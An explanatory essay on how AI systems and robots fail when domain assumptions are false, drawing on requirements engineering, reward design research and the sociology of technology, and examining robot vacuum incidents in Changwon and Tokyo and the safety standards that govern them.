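# How AI systems fail when homes, bodies and routines differ from what their designers assumed

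## How an unstated assumption becomes part of a specification

Designers of robots and other AI systems have to make assumptions about people and places they will mostly never see. The maker of a robot vacuum assumes that a floor holds furniture, dust and perhaps a cat. The maker of a camera that watches drivers for drowsiness assumes that an alert person's eyes open to a certain width. These assumptions are true for most customers, which is probably why designers rarely write them down. When one is false, the system can fail even though nothing in it is broken. A robot vacuum, for example, may pull in the hair of someone asleep on the floor.

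Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for before anyone builds it, has the most exact account of how an unstated assumption becomes part of a specification. Machine learning researchers and sociologists of technology have approached much the same problem in other ways.

### What people want and what the machine does

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how an unstated assumption becomes part of a specification in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave later summed up the paper by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The environment is the part of the world where the machine will act and where people will judge its effects.

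A *requirement* is something people want to be true in the world once the system is in use, such as a clean floor and nobody hurt. A *specification* is what the system itself must do, whether its makers put that in words, rules, a reward function, training data or test criteria. A *domain assumption* is a claim about the place of use or its people that must be true for a system that meets the specification to meet the requirement too. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, distinguishes the three by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain assumptions describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it.

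Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assertions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Other writers put D or K for E.) The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor when somebody presses the button. The controller can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft, so its specification relies on facts about the equipment. The sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor position, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below level. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 14 inches,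 the controller still meets its specification, but there is a step of almost six inches between the car and the floor.

A false assumption removes the guarantee that the requirement R will be met. R may still be met by luck or because someone present compensates, so a false assumption can persist for years.

The formula also helps explain how assumptions become hidden. On Jackson's definition, a specification contains enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. To write one, an engineer replaces each thing in a requirement that the machine cannot sense with something it can. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car's automatic handbrake, which should release when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect that intention, so the engineer substitutes pressure on the accelerator, and then substitutes a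 rise in engine speed for that pressure. The resulting specification is to release the brake when engine speed rises. Each substitution assumes that one condition holds if and only if the other does, but the specification leaves these assumptions out, and one of them is false. On a hot day, the air conditioner raises the engine speed by itself, and the brake releases with nobody's foot on the pedal. A programmer who received only the specification would have no way to spot the problem.

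Van Lamsweerde also cites a real case, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day. He writes that the incident might have come from an implicit belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a film of water, the aircraft can slide while its wheels stay still.

Some assumptions hold in one country but not in another. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses a traffic light as an example. The specification is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification meets the requirement only if drivers obey the law, cars work, and the electricity stays on. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler say power cuts are rare enough to ignore in their part of the world. Elsewhere, the specification might need an extra clause under which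 a back-up battery flashes red in all directions, turning the junction into a four-way stop. They recommend deciding which assumptions to guard against by weighing how likely each is to fail and how serious the failure would be. This is sensible advice, but the answer depends on the place, so an engineer who considers only local conditions may get an answer that is wrong elsewhere.

Installing a machine changes the place around it, so E has to describe the place as it will be afterwards. This includes how people's habits will change, which Jackson calls notoriously hard to predict. A household that used to vacuum while awake, because someone had to push the machine, may start running a robot vacuum while everyone is asleep.

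According to *tl;dr* (2024), an essay on AI and software engineering, missing or incorrect domain assumptions are a major factor in software failures, and AI's reliance on data adds new assumptions, for instance about whether the data will drift.

### A reward designed for a world without lava

Many robots get their instructions as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes so that a planning program can pick the path with the highest total. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and she writes a reward that works well on both. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so if the robot comes across lava, the planner may send the robot straight through it.

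Their proposal is to treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and to read that evidence only against the world she had in mind when she wrote it. In symbols, let w̃ be the weights she wrote down, w\* the weights that would capture her real aim, and M̃ the world she was thinking of. The model supposes that

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the average true reward, scored by w\*, that a robot would earn by following w̃ in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. In other words, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the places they consider. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each candidate w\*.

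M̃ contains no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the calculation. Every possible weight, from a large bonus to a large penalty, fits the evidence equally well, so Alice's omission of lava doesn't imply that she is indifferent to it. The planner draws a set of candidate rewards from this distribution and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across them. Since some candidates penalise lava heavily, the chosen path avoids it.

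Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a correct indicator for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. It did about as well when Alice fitted her reward to raw sensor readings, with no indicator for lava. When the robot sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target before scoring it, every method did much worse, because the robot could easily classify a lava cell as a target.

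M̃ corresponds to E in the formula. It is a domain assumption that nobody had to state, because it consisted of the maps Alice happened to use. The 2017 paper makes that assumption usable, but concedes that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. It also uses a simple model of the designer and leaves systematically biased errors to later work. That is a large omission for household robots, because a team whose members all sleep in beds will overlook people who sleep on the floor every time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up, has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines them, which helps with the variety she thinks to include. The terrain classifier result shows that the robot must also be able to recognize a novel thing as novel, and a sleeper's hair on the floor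 looks like what a vacuum cleaner is meant to pick up.

### Akrich's script

Neither account explains much about why designers picture one world and overlook another, a question the sociologist Madeleine Akrich took up in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers form hypotheses about a thing's users, including their skills, tastes and motives, and build those hypotheses into its physical form. She calls the result a *script* because, like a film script, it sets out the actors, the setting and what the actors are to do, though real users may not follow it.

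Her central example is a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp, that a French government agency promoted for poorer countries, partly to help French makers of solar cells find a market. When Akrich followed the kit to Africa, she found that the wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so installers had trouble fitting it to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or batteries. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach.

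Each of these choices had a reason. Short wires lose less power. Non-standard plugs and a missing switch keep people from damaging the circuit by tampering with it. Direct current is cheaper, but a local electrician used to alternating current might connect the panel the wrong way round. The designers wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances, and they had to satisfy their clients, the donor agency and the receiving government, neither of which would use the lamp. Akrich writes that the resulting kit "would tolerate only a docile user". She admits that the plugs had not struck her as important before she left Paris, and that she saw the assumption in them only after watching people it did not fit.

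An assumption can also become true because people rearrange their lives around it. In the Ivory Coast, villages held land collectively and elders allotted it according to need. The authorities would only electrify villages that had permanent plots and separated public from private land, because the lines were to run over public land. Villages that wanted power, and the better schools and clinics they expected to follow, had to change how they held land, and the grid then worked as planned.

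### Telling a specification failure from other failures

A *specification failure* is harm or loss of function that occurs even though the system did what its specification required. A failure counts as one if a perfect implementation of the written specification would still have failed. The handbrake failure meets this test, but the accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine do not. Jackson attributes them to fairly straightforward programming errors, which correct code would have removed.

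The answer is also no for a *robustness failure*, in which a system stops doing what its makers specified because conditions differ from those they developed it under. Machine learning researchers call this difference distribution shift. Suppose a specification requires a car to detect pedestrians at any hour, but its detector, trained on daylight pictures, misses them at dusk. The answer is no in this case because a perfect detector would have detected them.

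Identifying user error takes a second question, because a perfect implementation can also fail when a user makes a mistake. Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions about how things are from *expectations*, which are assumptions about what people will do and may need written procedures to ensure that they do it. "The user will clear the floor before each run" is an expectation. User error is a fair description if people in the place of use could readily have met the expectation and one of them did not, but the expectation is at fault if meeting it would mean giving up the way they sleep. Safety standards mark this boundary with the terms "intended use" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Akrich found the same dispute over the lighting kit, with its makers blaming misuse and its users blaming the design.

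Even after both questions are asked, one event can fit two descriptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the lava story as a misspecified reward, but in the same passage they say that the terrain predictor "goes haywire" on an input unlike its training data. Their experiments distinguish the two failures. When the robot has a correct lava indicator and drives into the lava anyway, only the reward is at fault. When a classifier mistakes lava for the target, the reward and the perception have both failed, so either label is accurate.

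A learned system has several specifications at once. Suppose a floor robot has a written rule to avoid people, but its makers trained and tested its detector on pictures of people standing up. The robot runs into someone lying down. Under the written rule, this is a robustness failure, because a perfect implementation would have stopped. But the detector did everything specified by the training pictures and the test, so by that standard the specification was wrong. Either diagnosis means little unless the specification is stated. The diagnosis also affects what engineers do next, because they would respond to a robustness failure by making the detector sturdier and to a wrong specification by going back to consider who might be on the floor.

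Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply Zave and Jackson's formula to machine learning. They varied pedestrians and weather in a driving simulator and looked for scenes in which an automatic brake failed. The failures included scenes with children who appeared small to the camera, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They allow each failure to be repaired by changing the system, refining the requirement, or stating the domain more narrowly so that the maker promises less. They set aside any failure outside the intended domain as "spurious".

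The third repair, narrowing the domain, can be reasonable for a car, since a driver can wait for extreme fog to lift. It deserves suspicion in a home, because a family living in one room cannot wait for the room to change. The repair leaves the machine unchanged, and if its maker limits the domain to homes with beds, every contact with someone sleeping on the floor counts as a spurious failure. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that their search finds failures only within the range of scenes somebody has chosen to describe.

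### Culture as a difference in rates

Culture here means practices that are more common in some populations than in others, though they also vary widely within each country. Sleeping on the floor is an example. Many people own beds in countries where floor bedding is common, and people in countries where it is rare still lie on the floor to ease a bad back or because they have fallen and cannot get up. A cultural explanation of a failure is therefore a claim that a domain assumption is false more often in one population than in another.

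An example with invented numbers shows how much a rate can matter. One model of floor robot is used in two groups of homes and makes 300 runs a year in each home. A person is lying in its path on 1 run in 1,000 in the first group and 1 run in 20 in the second. The robot's sensors usually detect the person, but it makes contact in 1 encounter out of 10.

| Invented figures | First stock | Second stock |
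|---|---|---|
| Runs with a person lying in the path | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Encounters per robot per year | 0.3 | 15 |
| Contacts per robot per year | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Contacts per year among 10,000 robots | 300 | 15,000 |

With identical hardware and software, the robot would be expected to make fifty times as many contacts in the second housing stock as in the first. The average home would have a contact every 33 years in the first stock, compared with every eight months in the second. To match the first stock's rate in the second, the engineers would have to cut the robot's misses from 1 encounter in 10 to 1 in 500, which may well require a different sensor.

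These averages hide differences between households. Suppose, again hypothetically, that some homes have a person on the floor during 1 run in 5 and the rest never do. To match the averages in the table, homes of the first kind would make up 1 in 200 of the first stock and 1 in 4 of the second. Each of them could expect six contacts a year in either stock. A family deciding whether to buy the robot could therefore judge its risk from its own habits, whatever country it lived in.

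But the country where the maker tests the robot affects what it learns. A pilot in 20 homes picked at random from the first stock would include no floor-sleeping household about nine times in ten, and the team would truthfully report that the robot had touched nobody. In the second stock, a pilot of the same size would miss such households about three times in a thousand. A company that tests only in its own country can work honestly and carefully and never learn that it has made an assumption.

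Real households would not put up with six contacts a year. After the first, many would run the robot only when the floor was empty, and the count would drop towards zero even though the specification had not changed. These households would have made the assumption true by their own effort, much as the Ivorian villages did for the grid, and a tally of injuries would not show that effort.

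## Robot vacuums in Korean and Japanese homes

In February 2015, firefighters in Changwon, South Korea, freed a woman whose hair had wound into a robot vacuum while she napped on the floor. Four years later, the Tokyo Fire Department reported two fires that started after a robot vacuum had pushed an electric heater against something flammable. Nothing in the published accounts points to a broken part in any of these machines. The evidence is stronger for the Tokyo fires, which the fire department supported with its own experiments, than for the Changwon incident, which was reported around the world as a comic news item.

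### Sensing, steering and sweeping

A robot vacuum uses one set of parts to find its way around a room and another to pick up what is on the floor. *우리집 청소박사 로봇청소기*, which Nam wrote for South Korea's standards agency in 2006, explains the basic design. Sensors at the front detect walls and furniture so that the machine can change direction. Some models detect an obstacle only by bumping into it, some use light or ultrasound to turn away before they touch it, and some do both. Cliff sensors keep the machine from driving off a stair, and another sensor detects a wheel that has dropped. Underneath, a rotating brush sweeps up dirt, and suction carries it into a bin. Cheap models at the time had only a few sensors, steered by bumping into things, and relied more on sweeping than on suction. Expensive ones had about twenty sensors.

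Most robot vacuums also have an overload cut-out. When something jams the brush, its motor draws more current, and the controller switches the motor off once the current passes a limit. Many robot vacuums run on a schedule. Panasonic's *取扱説明書 ロボット掃除機（家庭用）品番 MC-RS300*, the manual for one Japanese model, explains how to schedule cleaning by weekday and time, so the machine can start when nobody is in the room or awake.

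In this basic design, nothing in the machine distinguishes dirt from other things. The brush picks up anything beneath it that is light and loose enough. The machine is therefore designed, roughly, to sweep up whatever lies flat and turn away from whatever stands up. This cleans the floor without hurting anyone only if nothing lying flat is attached to a person and upright things stay put when the machine touches them. The first assumption failed in Changwon, where something flat on the floor was attached to a person, and the second failed in Tokyo, where something upright moved.

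### A nap in Changwon

CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) gives the fullest account of a robot vacuum catching a woman's hair. Mrs Ryu, aged 52, started her vacuum and lay down on the floor for a nap, and the machine pulled in the ends of her hair. She told the South Korean broadcaster MBC that she looked for the power switch, but the machine kept running and her head began to hurt. She called the emergency services from the floor. According to Kotaku Australia's *Robot Vacuum Attempts To Chew Owner's Head Off*, she was at home alone, and the firefighters had to dismantle the vacuum. This took about half an hour, according to Cult of Mac.

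Reports disagree about the date. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), a reprint from the *Daily Telegraph*, gives 3 January, and Reviewed (2015) gives 5 February. CBS News printed a photograph of the rescue dated 3 February. That date is the most likely because the photograph came from Changwon Fire Station, whose staff were there. The January date has the same day of the month, so it looks like a mistake.

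Reports also describe the amount of hair differently. Reviewed gives the length the vacuum took in, about 5 centimetres, while WTOP (2015) gives the number of strands she lost, about ten. The vacuum must have caught far more than ten strands, because one of the firefighters told MBC that so much hair had gone in that they could not take the machine apart without proper equipment.

Accounts differ less on when the vacuum stopped. Cult of Mac quotes the Korea Bizwire news site as saying it stopped after one to two minutes, and TimesLIVE says one minute. Either would have given Ryu time to look for the switch while the brush was still turning. The overload cut-out probably stopped the vacuum, though nobody published an examination of the machine.

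Some early reports blamed a Roomba, the best-known robot vacuum. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, did so, then added a note that the Roomba's maker, iRobot, had denied it. McGrath (2015), in *Disaster strikes when woman falls asleep on the floor*, quotes a longer denial, in which iRobot said that a Roomba's cleaning system switches off when the machine is not on the ground. That feature protects someone who picks the machine up, but it would have done little for Ryu, whose vacuum was on the ground when it caught her hair. None of these reports identifies the vacuum's actual make.

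Hair spread on the floor is too flat for a robot vacuum's bumper to touch and too thin for most obstacle sensors of that period to detect. The front of the machine would have passed over the ends of the hair before reaching Ryu's head, and the brush would have wound them in like any thread. According to Cult of Mac, the Changwon fire service believed that the vacuum had mistaken the hair for debris, but a machine of the basic design does not identify what it picks up. The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* is closer, finding "no indication the vacuum was doing anything other than obeying its programming". On that reading it was a specification failure, though this is an inference from how such machines work, because the specification never became public.

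The designers wrongly assumed that anything flat enough to pass under the front of the machine was not part of a person. This assumption affected both the sensors, which were positioned to detect upright obstacles and drops, and the cut-out. A cut-out set to protect the brush motor can allow a pull much stronger than one that hurts a scalp, and Ryu was in pain before the machine stopped.

The way to release a jammed brush is also designed for someone standing over the machine with both hands free. Tapo's *로봇 청소기의 메인 브러시에 이물질이 걸려 있을 때 문제 해결 방법*, a help page for a current brand, tells owners to lift the robot, take off the brush cover and pull out the brush. According to Samsung's *Why has the BESPOKE Jet Bot AI+ stopped during cleaning?*, the emergency switch on one Samsung model is on the underside. Putting the brush and switch there is sensible when the jam is a sock, but a person whose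 own hair is in the brush can hardly turn the machine over. When the cut-out stopped Ryu's vacuum, her hair was still caught in it.

Running the vacuum over a wig pinned to the floor at one end would have shown within an afternoon that it could catch the hair of someone lying there. Asking owners where they rest during the day might have prompted that test.

Most homes in South Korea have underfloor heating, so the floor is a warm place to lie in February. According to CBS News, middle-aged and elderly people there often prefer to rest on hard floors, and Western mattresses and bed frames became widely available in the 1990s, when Ryu was already in her late twenties or thirties. These descriptions make it likely that robot vacuums encounter sleepers more often in South Korea than in, say, Britain, but they don't include counts that would show how much more often.

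### Two heater fires in Tokyo

The Tokyo Fire Department's *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！*, a press release of 8 February 2019, warns of fires involving electric heaters and robot vacuums. In one such fire, in December 2018, a robot vacuum was running in an apartment living room where an electric heater stood 50 centimetres from the sofa. The resident was downstairs when the fire alarm sounded, and returned to find a fire and the heater touching the sofa. The fire damaged furniture but hurt nobody.

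The other fire broke out in February 2019, while the resident was out and the robot vacuum was on a timer. Somebody who worked nearby saw smoke coming from a window. A heater that had stood under a desk had changed position and started the fire, which burned 20 square metres of the flat, again without injuries.

Nobody saw the vacuum move either heater, so the department tried to reproduce the accident. It placed an electric heater on wooden flooring like the floor at the fire scene and ran a robot vacuum by the same maker. The vacuum pushed the heater and, depending on where it made contact, also turned it, so objects beside or behind the heater could end up facing the hot element. The vacuum could also catch the heater's power cord and drag the heater in an unexpected direction. These experiments show that the explanation is physically possible, which nobody established for Changwon. They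 do not prove that the vacuum moved the heater in the empty flat, although there are few other explanations for a heater that moved while nobody was home.

A robot vacuum can push a heater up to a sofa even when its bumper works. Suppose, for a rough calculation with invented figures, that a 2-kilogram heater stands on a smooth floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3. It starts to slide under a push of about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram bag of rice. If the vacuum travels at 30 centimetres a second and takes a fifth of a second to stop after touching the heater, it pushes the heater 6 centimetres at each contact. Nine contacts from the same side would close a 50-centimetre gap to the sofa, even if the vacuum turned away correctly each time.

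A heater can quickly set fire to something it touches. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), which investigates product accidents, reports in *電気ストーブの事故* that in its reconstructions, laundry touching an electric heater caught fire after 2 minutes 45 seconds, and a futon after 16 minutes 30 seconds.

The fire department advised people to read the conditions of use in the manual and to unplug electric heaters before running a robot vacuum automatically. Unplugging a heater is safer than switching it off, because heaters sometimes come on by accident. NITE's *衣類や布団などの可燃物の接触に注意！* (2020) reports four such cases among 182 fires in which something flammable had touched a heater. The department did not explain why the heater in the empty flat was on.

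### Why the heater's safety switch does not help

Many Japanese electric heaters have a switch meant for roughly this kind of accident. NITE's *ストーブとの程よい距離感が大切です* (2025), a guide to heater safety, describes a function that cuts the heat when an earthquake or a knock topples the heater. Members of Japan's electrical manufacturers' association began adding it in 1996, and since a rule change in July 2017, new heaters must not heat at all while lying on their side or back. On many models, the sensor is a button on the underside that the floor holds down while the heater is upright. NITE tells owners to test the function by tipping the heater over while it is on and checking that the heat stops.

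A heater that stays upright as it slides across the floor keeps that button pressed. This conclusion rests on how the switch works, because NITE's guide does not cover this case and the fire department's release does not mention tip-over switches. A few heaters have no button underneath and must detect a fall in some other way, but sliding upright would not trigger those either.

A robot vacuum is also much more likely to slide a heater than to topple it, because it pushes so low. Suppose a steady push at height *h* is just strong enough to overcome friction. The heater tips over only if

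μh > a

where μ is the friction coefficient between heater and floor, and *a* is the distance from the middle of the heater's base to its edge. With μ at 0.3 and *a* at 10 centimetres, the push has to land higher than 33 centimetres. An adult's knee is above that height, and the top of a typical robot vacuum is only about 10 centimetres off the floor. (A rug or an uneven board could still trip the heater, and a sharp blow behaves differently from a steady push.) The tip-over switch therefore contains an assumption about what will disturb the heater, namely a falling person, a passing leg or an earthquake. It does not cover a machine that pushes gently at ankle height.

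The fires are therefore best understood as a conflict between two products, each safe on its own assumptions. A heater is safe if it stays where its owner put it, well away from the sofa, and a vacuum does no harm by nudging a chair a few centimetres. Jackson's warning that a new machine changes the environment applies here to the environment of another company's machine, because the vacuum moved a heater that was safe only if it stayed in place.

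The problem came partly from the vacuum's bumper, which registers contact whether or not the obstacle moves, and partly from the heater's switch and the clearances in its manual, which assume the heater stays still. An engineer could have found the problem as the fire department did, by running a vacuum in a room with a heater. Each company had reason to test its own product, but it is less clear who was responsible for testing them together.

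### Whether culture explains either case

People nap on floors and plug in portable heaters in many countries, so neither habit is specific to Korea or Japan. The Changwon case still has a reasonable link to Korean homes, because press descriptions of floor living suggest that floor naps are more common in South Korea, though none of the reports measured this. That does not show that a foreign designer misunderstood Korean homes. Nam counted about thirty models on the South Korean market as early as 2006, and nobody named the make of Ryu's vacuum, so its designers may well have been Korean and have napped on warm floors themselves. If so, they knew that people sleep on floors but did not connect this with the brush.

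The cultural explanation is much weaker for the Tokyo case. It involved a light heater, a smooth wooden floor, something flammable nearby and a vacuum running unattended, all of which could be found in a flat in Manchester. Many Japanese homes heat one room at a time, using portable heaters on the floor, but comparing the risk between countries would require figures on how often people in each leave a heater where a robot vacuum runs.

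The Japanese figures do show that heaters can start fires when they touch something flammable. NITE recorded 1,361 fires involving heaters in the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019. Such contact was the largest single cause it listed, with 187 fires, 97 of them involving electric heaters. In 77 of the 182 contact fires whose circumstances NITE could establish, the user had walked away from a running heater. From 2020 to 2024, NITE recorded 208 accidents with electric heaters and electric fan heaters, in which 19 people died. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *ストーブの安全な取扱いについて* (2026) ranks heaters third among the ignition sources in fatal home fires in 2024, behind tobacco and electrical appliances.

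NITE describes a 2013 fire in Kanagawa in which a legless floor chair came into contact with a gas heater while no one was home. A pet was loose in the room and may have caused the contact. In 2020 NITE mentioned robot vacuums and pets together when it advised people to switch heaters off before leaving the room. The comparison seems right, because this hazard existed in homes with dogs before there were robot vacuums, and a designer could have learned about it from dog owners anywhere.

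After the Changwon incident, The Week's *Korean housewife 'attacked' by robot vacuum cleaner* reported that Korea Bizwire had advised people in Korea and Japan to be careful around household robots, since sitting, sleeping and eating on the floor are common in both countries. But heated floors are more common in Korea, and a home with one has less need of a portable heater. A design team that knew only that people in East Asia live close to the floor might have anticipated the Changwon incident but not the one in Tokyo.

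### Warnings in the manual

Nobody can check whether the makers had warned people about these accidents, because the make of Ryu's vacuum is not known and the fire department did not name the vacuums in the Tokyo fires. Instructions for other models at least show what makers tend to ask of owners. Panasonic tells owners in a caution sheet to put dogs and cats in a cage or another room. Vorwerk, in *What happens if my child or pet sits on the robot vacuum*, asks owners to keep children and pets away from the machine. Anker, in *Robot Vacuum 3-in-1 E20 安全に関する注意事項*, asks them to watch both while it runs. None of these warnings would have applied to a 52-year-old woman who started the vacuum herself.

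Panasonic's sheet also lists things to clear away or fence off before cleaning, including appliance cords, strings, belts and the fringes of floor cushions. The company had evidently considered homes where people sit on the floor. But the sheet's stated reason for clearing these things is that they can stop the machine or become tangled, which is a concern about the cleaning. The Tokyo experiments showed another reason to worry about a cord, since it may be attached to a hot heater. Anker's instructions similarly mention hair, along with dust and lint, only as something to keep clear of the machine's openings.

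A warning is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, so the makers' defence depends on how easily people could have followed it. A rule against lying down near a vacuum you have just switched on is easy to follow. CBS News reported that Ryu started the machine and then lay down, in which case a maker who had printed that rule would have a fair defence. The Register reported that she had forgotten the vacuum was set to run. The defence is weaker in that case, because people buy a robot with a schedule so that they can forget about it.

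The heater rule has the same weakness, and the seasons make it worse. In September, an owner can safely schedule the vacuum to run at ten every weekday morning. The schedule is still active in November, when the heater comes out of storage. Someone then has to remember to unplug the heater every weekday morning for months, before a vacuum they no longer think about starts. According to NITE, 60% of the heater fires of the 2010s happened between December and February.

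Manuals for electric heaters mostly ask for at least a metre of clear space in front, but in a 2014 Tokyo government survey quoted by NITE, 63.1% of 520 people who used electric heaters kept things closer than that. The Tokyo Fire Department's leaflet *ＳＴＯＰ！ストーブ火災* (2024) describes a fire that started when a heater, left on under a dining table by someone who had gone out, touched a chair leg and a cushion. The leaflet does not mention a robot. A robot vacuum maker who assumes that heaters in real homes are off, unplugged or a metre from everything would be wrong about most of the surveyed users. How much carelessness a maker has to plan for is partly a matter for safety standards such as IEC 60335-2-2, which covers vacuum cleaners.

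The three homes appear to have met the broadest condition that makers set. Hitachi's *取扱説明書 日立ロボット掃除機 RV-EX1*, for example, limits that model to indoor household cleaning, which is what all three machines were doing.

### How much weight three incidents can bear

One minor injury and two fires are very few compared with the number of robots sold. Cult of Mac cites an International Federation of Robotics estimate that about four million domestic service robots, including lawnmowers, were sold in 2013 alone. The incidents give no reason to think that robot vacuums are dangerous in general, and a heater is a greater danger to a family than a robot vacuum.

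They are also a poor guide to how often the underlying events happen. Ryu's case became known because she was alone and had to call for help. If someone else had been in the room with scissors, the same accident would have left no record. A heater that moves 20 centimetres and touches nothing also leaves no record.

NITE's count of 187 contact fires in ten years includes only accidents reported to it, so some fires can go uncounted. The same 2020 publication reproduces figures from the fire service's white paper for heater fires in buildings of all kinds. These include 4,141 fires over nine years in which something flammable touched or fell on a heater. The two counts do not cover exactly the same things, but the second is more than twenty times the first, which suggests that NITE learns of only a small share of these fires. Its breakdown of contact fires also has no category for fires in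 which something moved the heater. An investigator who found a burnt heater against a burnt sofa would have to consider that a robot vacuum had moved it there, and the vacuum might have returned to its dock by then.

The Tokyo experiments avoid some of this problem because they do not depend on counting. In them, a vacuum by the same maker moved a heater on an ordinary floor. This shows that the assumption that obstacles stay put is false for light heaters on smooth floors. The experiments did not measure how often a moved heater ends up against a sofa, so they cannot show whether a redesign would be worth its cost. Unplugging the heater takes a household very little effort or money, and the small number of known fires is a fair reason to try that advice before a redesign.

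### Newer machines

The main change since 2015 is that many robot vacuums now have cameras and software that recognizes objects. LG's *AI 올인원 로봇청소기 강력한 성능은 기본, 위생까지 잡았다!* (2024) announced a model for the South Korean market that has a laser scanner and a colour camera and recognizes about 100 kinds of object. In 2025 and 2026, shops sold models of this generation alongside cheaper ones that still steer largely by touch. Many robot vacuums also let owners mark areas on a map for the robot to avoid, which works well for a heater that stays in one corner but less well for one that the owner moves from room to room.

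Makers have also worked on hair tangles, mainly because they are a nuisance, and several sell brushes shaped to keep long hair from winding around them. Such a brush might also release hair that is still attached to a person, but staying clear of loose hair doesn't guarantee that it will.

A robot vacuum's ability to recognize a hundred kinds of object helps only if those include heaters and people lying down. The robot also has to respond correctly to each. It can pass within a centimetre of a sock, but it has to avoid a heater's cord as well as its body, and the cord may run across half the room. It has to keep its brush at least the length of a sleeper's hair away from their head, which for some people is more than half a metre. A bumper that detects the head on contact does so too late to keep the hair out of the brush.

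## What safety standards count as a foreseeable home

Most companies that make vacuum cleaners build them to a safety standard, a document in which a committee sets out what a safe product of that kind must do and how to test it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical appliances, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other machines, including robots. Companies have to follow these standards only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it. A committee writing a standard for household machines has to make assumptions about the household, and those assumptions can affect every product built to that standard.

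### Use, misuse and lying on the floor

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, gives ISO and IEC committees a shared vocabulary. *Intended use* is use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of usage. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of users, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, has nearly the same definitions but ties intended use to the instructions alone.

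How easily someone can predict a behaviour depends on where they have lived. An engineer in Changwon could predict without research that someone will nap on a heated floor in February, while an engineer in Manchester might need to be told. Guide 51 mentions age and disability but has no rule about whose predictions count. The phrase "generally understood patterns of usage" likewise leaves open whose understanding counts. Guide 51 also defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, but a product sold in forty countries is used in many societies, whose values may differ.

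Both terms describe use of the product, which suits a drill better than a machine that runs by itself. Mrs Ryu was a user because she had switched on the vacuum that caught her hair. If a relative had switched it on, she would have been only a person asleep on the floor, neither using nor misusing it. *Guidance use conditions in standards*, a guide for people who draft standards, has a closer category, "other expected use", which covers uses beyond the manufacturer's information that nobody can regard as misuse. Cleaning a room while someone naps in it seems to belong there.

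Standards for medical devices also have a category of abnormal use, which includes acts such as sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information, according to the Johner Institute's *Foreseeable misuse abnormal use*. By that reasoning, someone who reads a warning against lying near the vacuum and does it anyway might be responsible for what happens, but someone who forgot that the vacuum was on a schedule would not.

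Whether a nap beside the vacuum is intended use or foreseeable misuse matters less to a designer than it might to a lawyer. ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider both, so the nap is excluded only if nobody foresees it.

### The ISO 12100 procedure

ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) sets out a method for designing any machine safely. The designer first gathers information, including drawings, regulations, accident records for similar machines and users' experience, and where practicable talks to people who may use the machine. The designer must not treat a lack of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk. This rule is useful for robot vacuums because their minor accidents mostly go unrecorded.

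The designer then writes down the machine's limits, including what it is for and where it will work. Use limits cover intended use, foreseeable misuse, the users' age, strength and abilities, and other people the machine might endanger. Space limits cover how far the machine moves and how much room people need around it. Time limits cover its working life and servicing. The fourth heading, other limits, includes temperature, dust and damp. ISO's draft revision of the standard keeps the same four headings.

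This step requires knowledge of local living habits. A factory robot's space limits may end at a fence, but a robot vacuum's include all the floor it can reach, so its designer needs to know what people do on floors. If the designer writes that people in the room will be standing, walking or sitting on furniture, they have excluded anyone sleeping on the floor before considering any hazards. In Jackson's formula, this step supplies E, the assertions about the environment.

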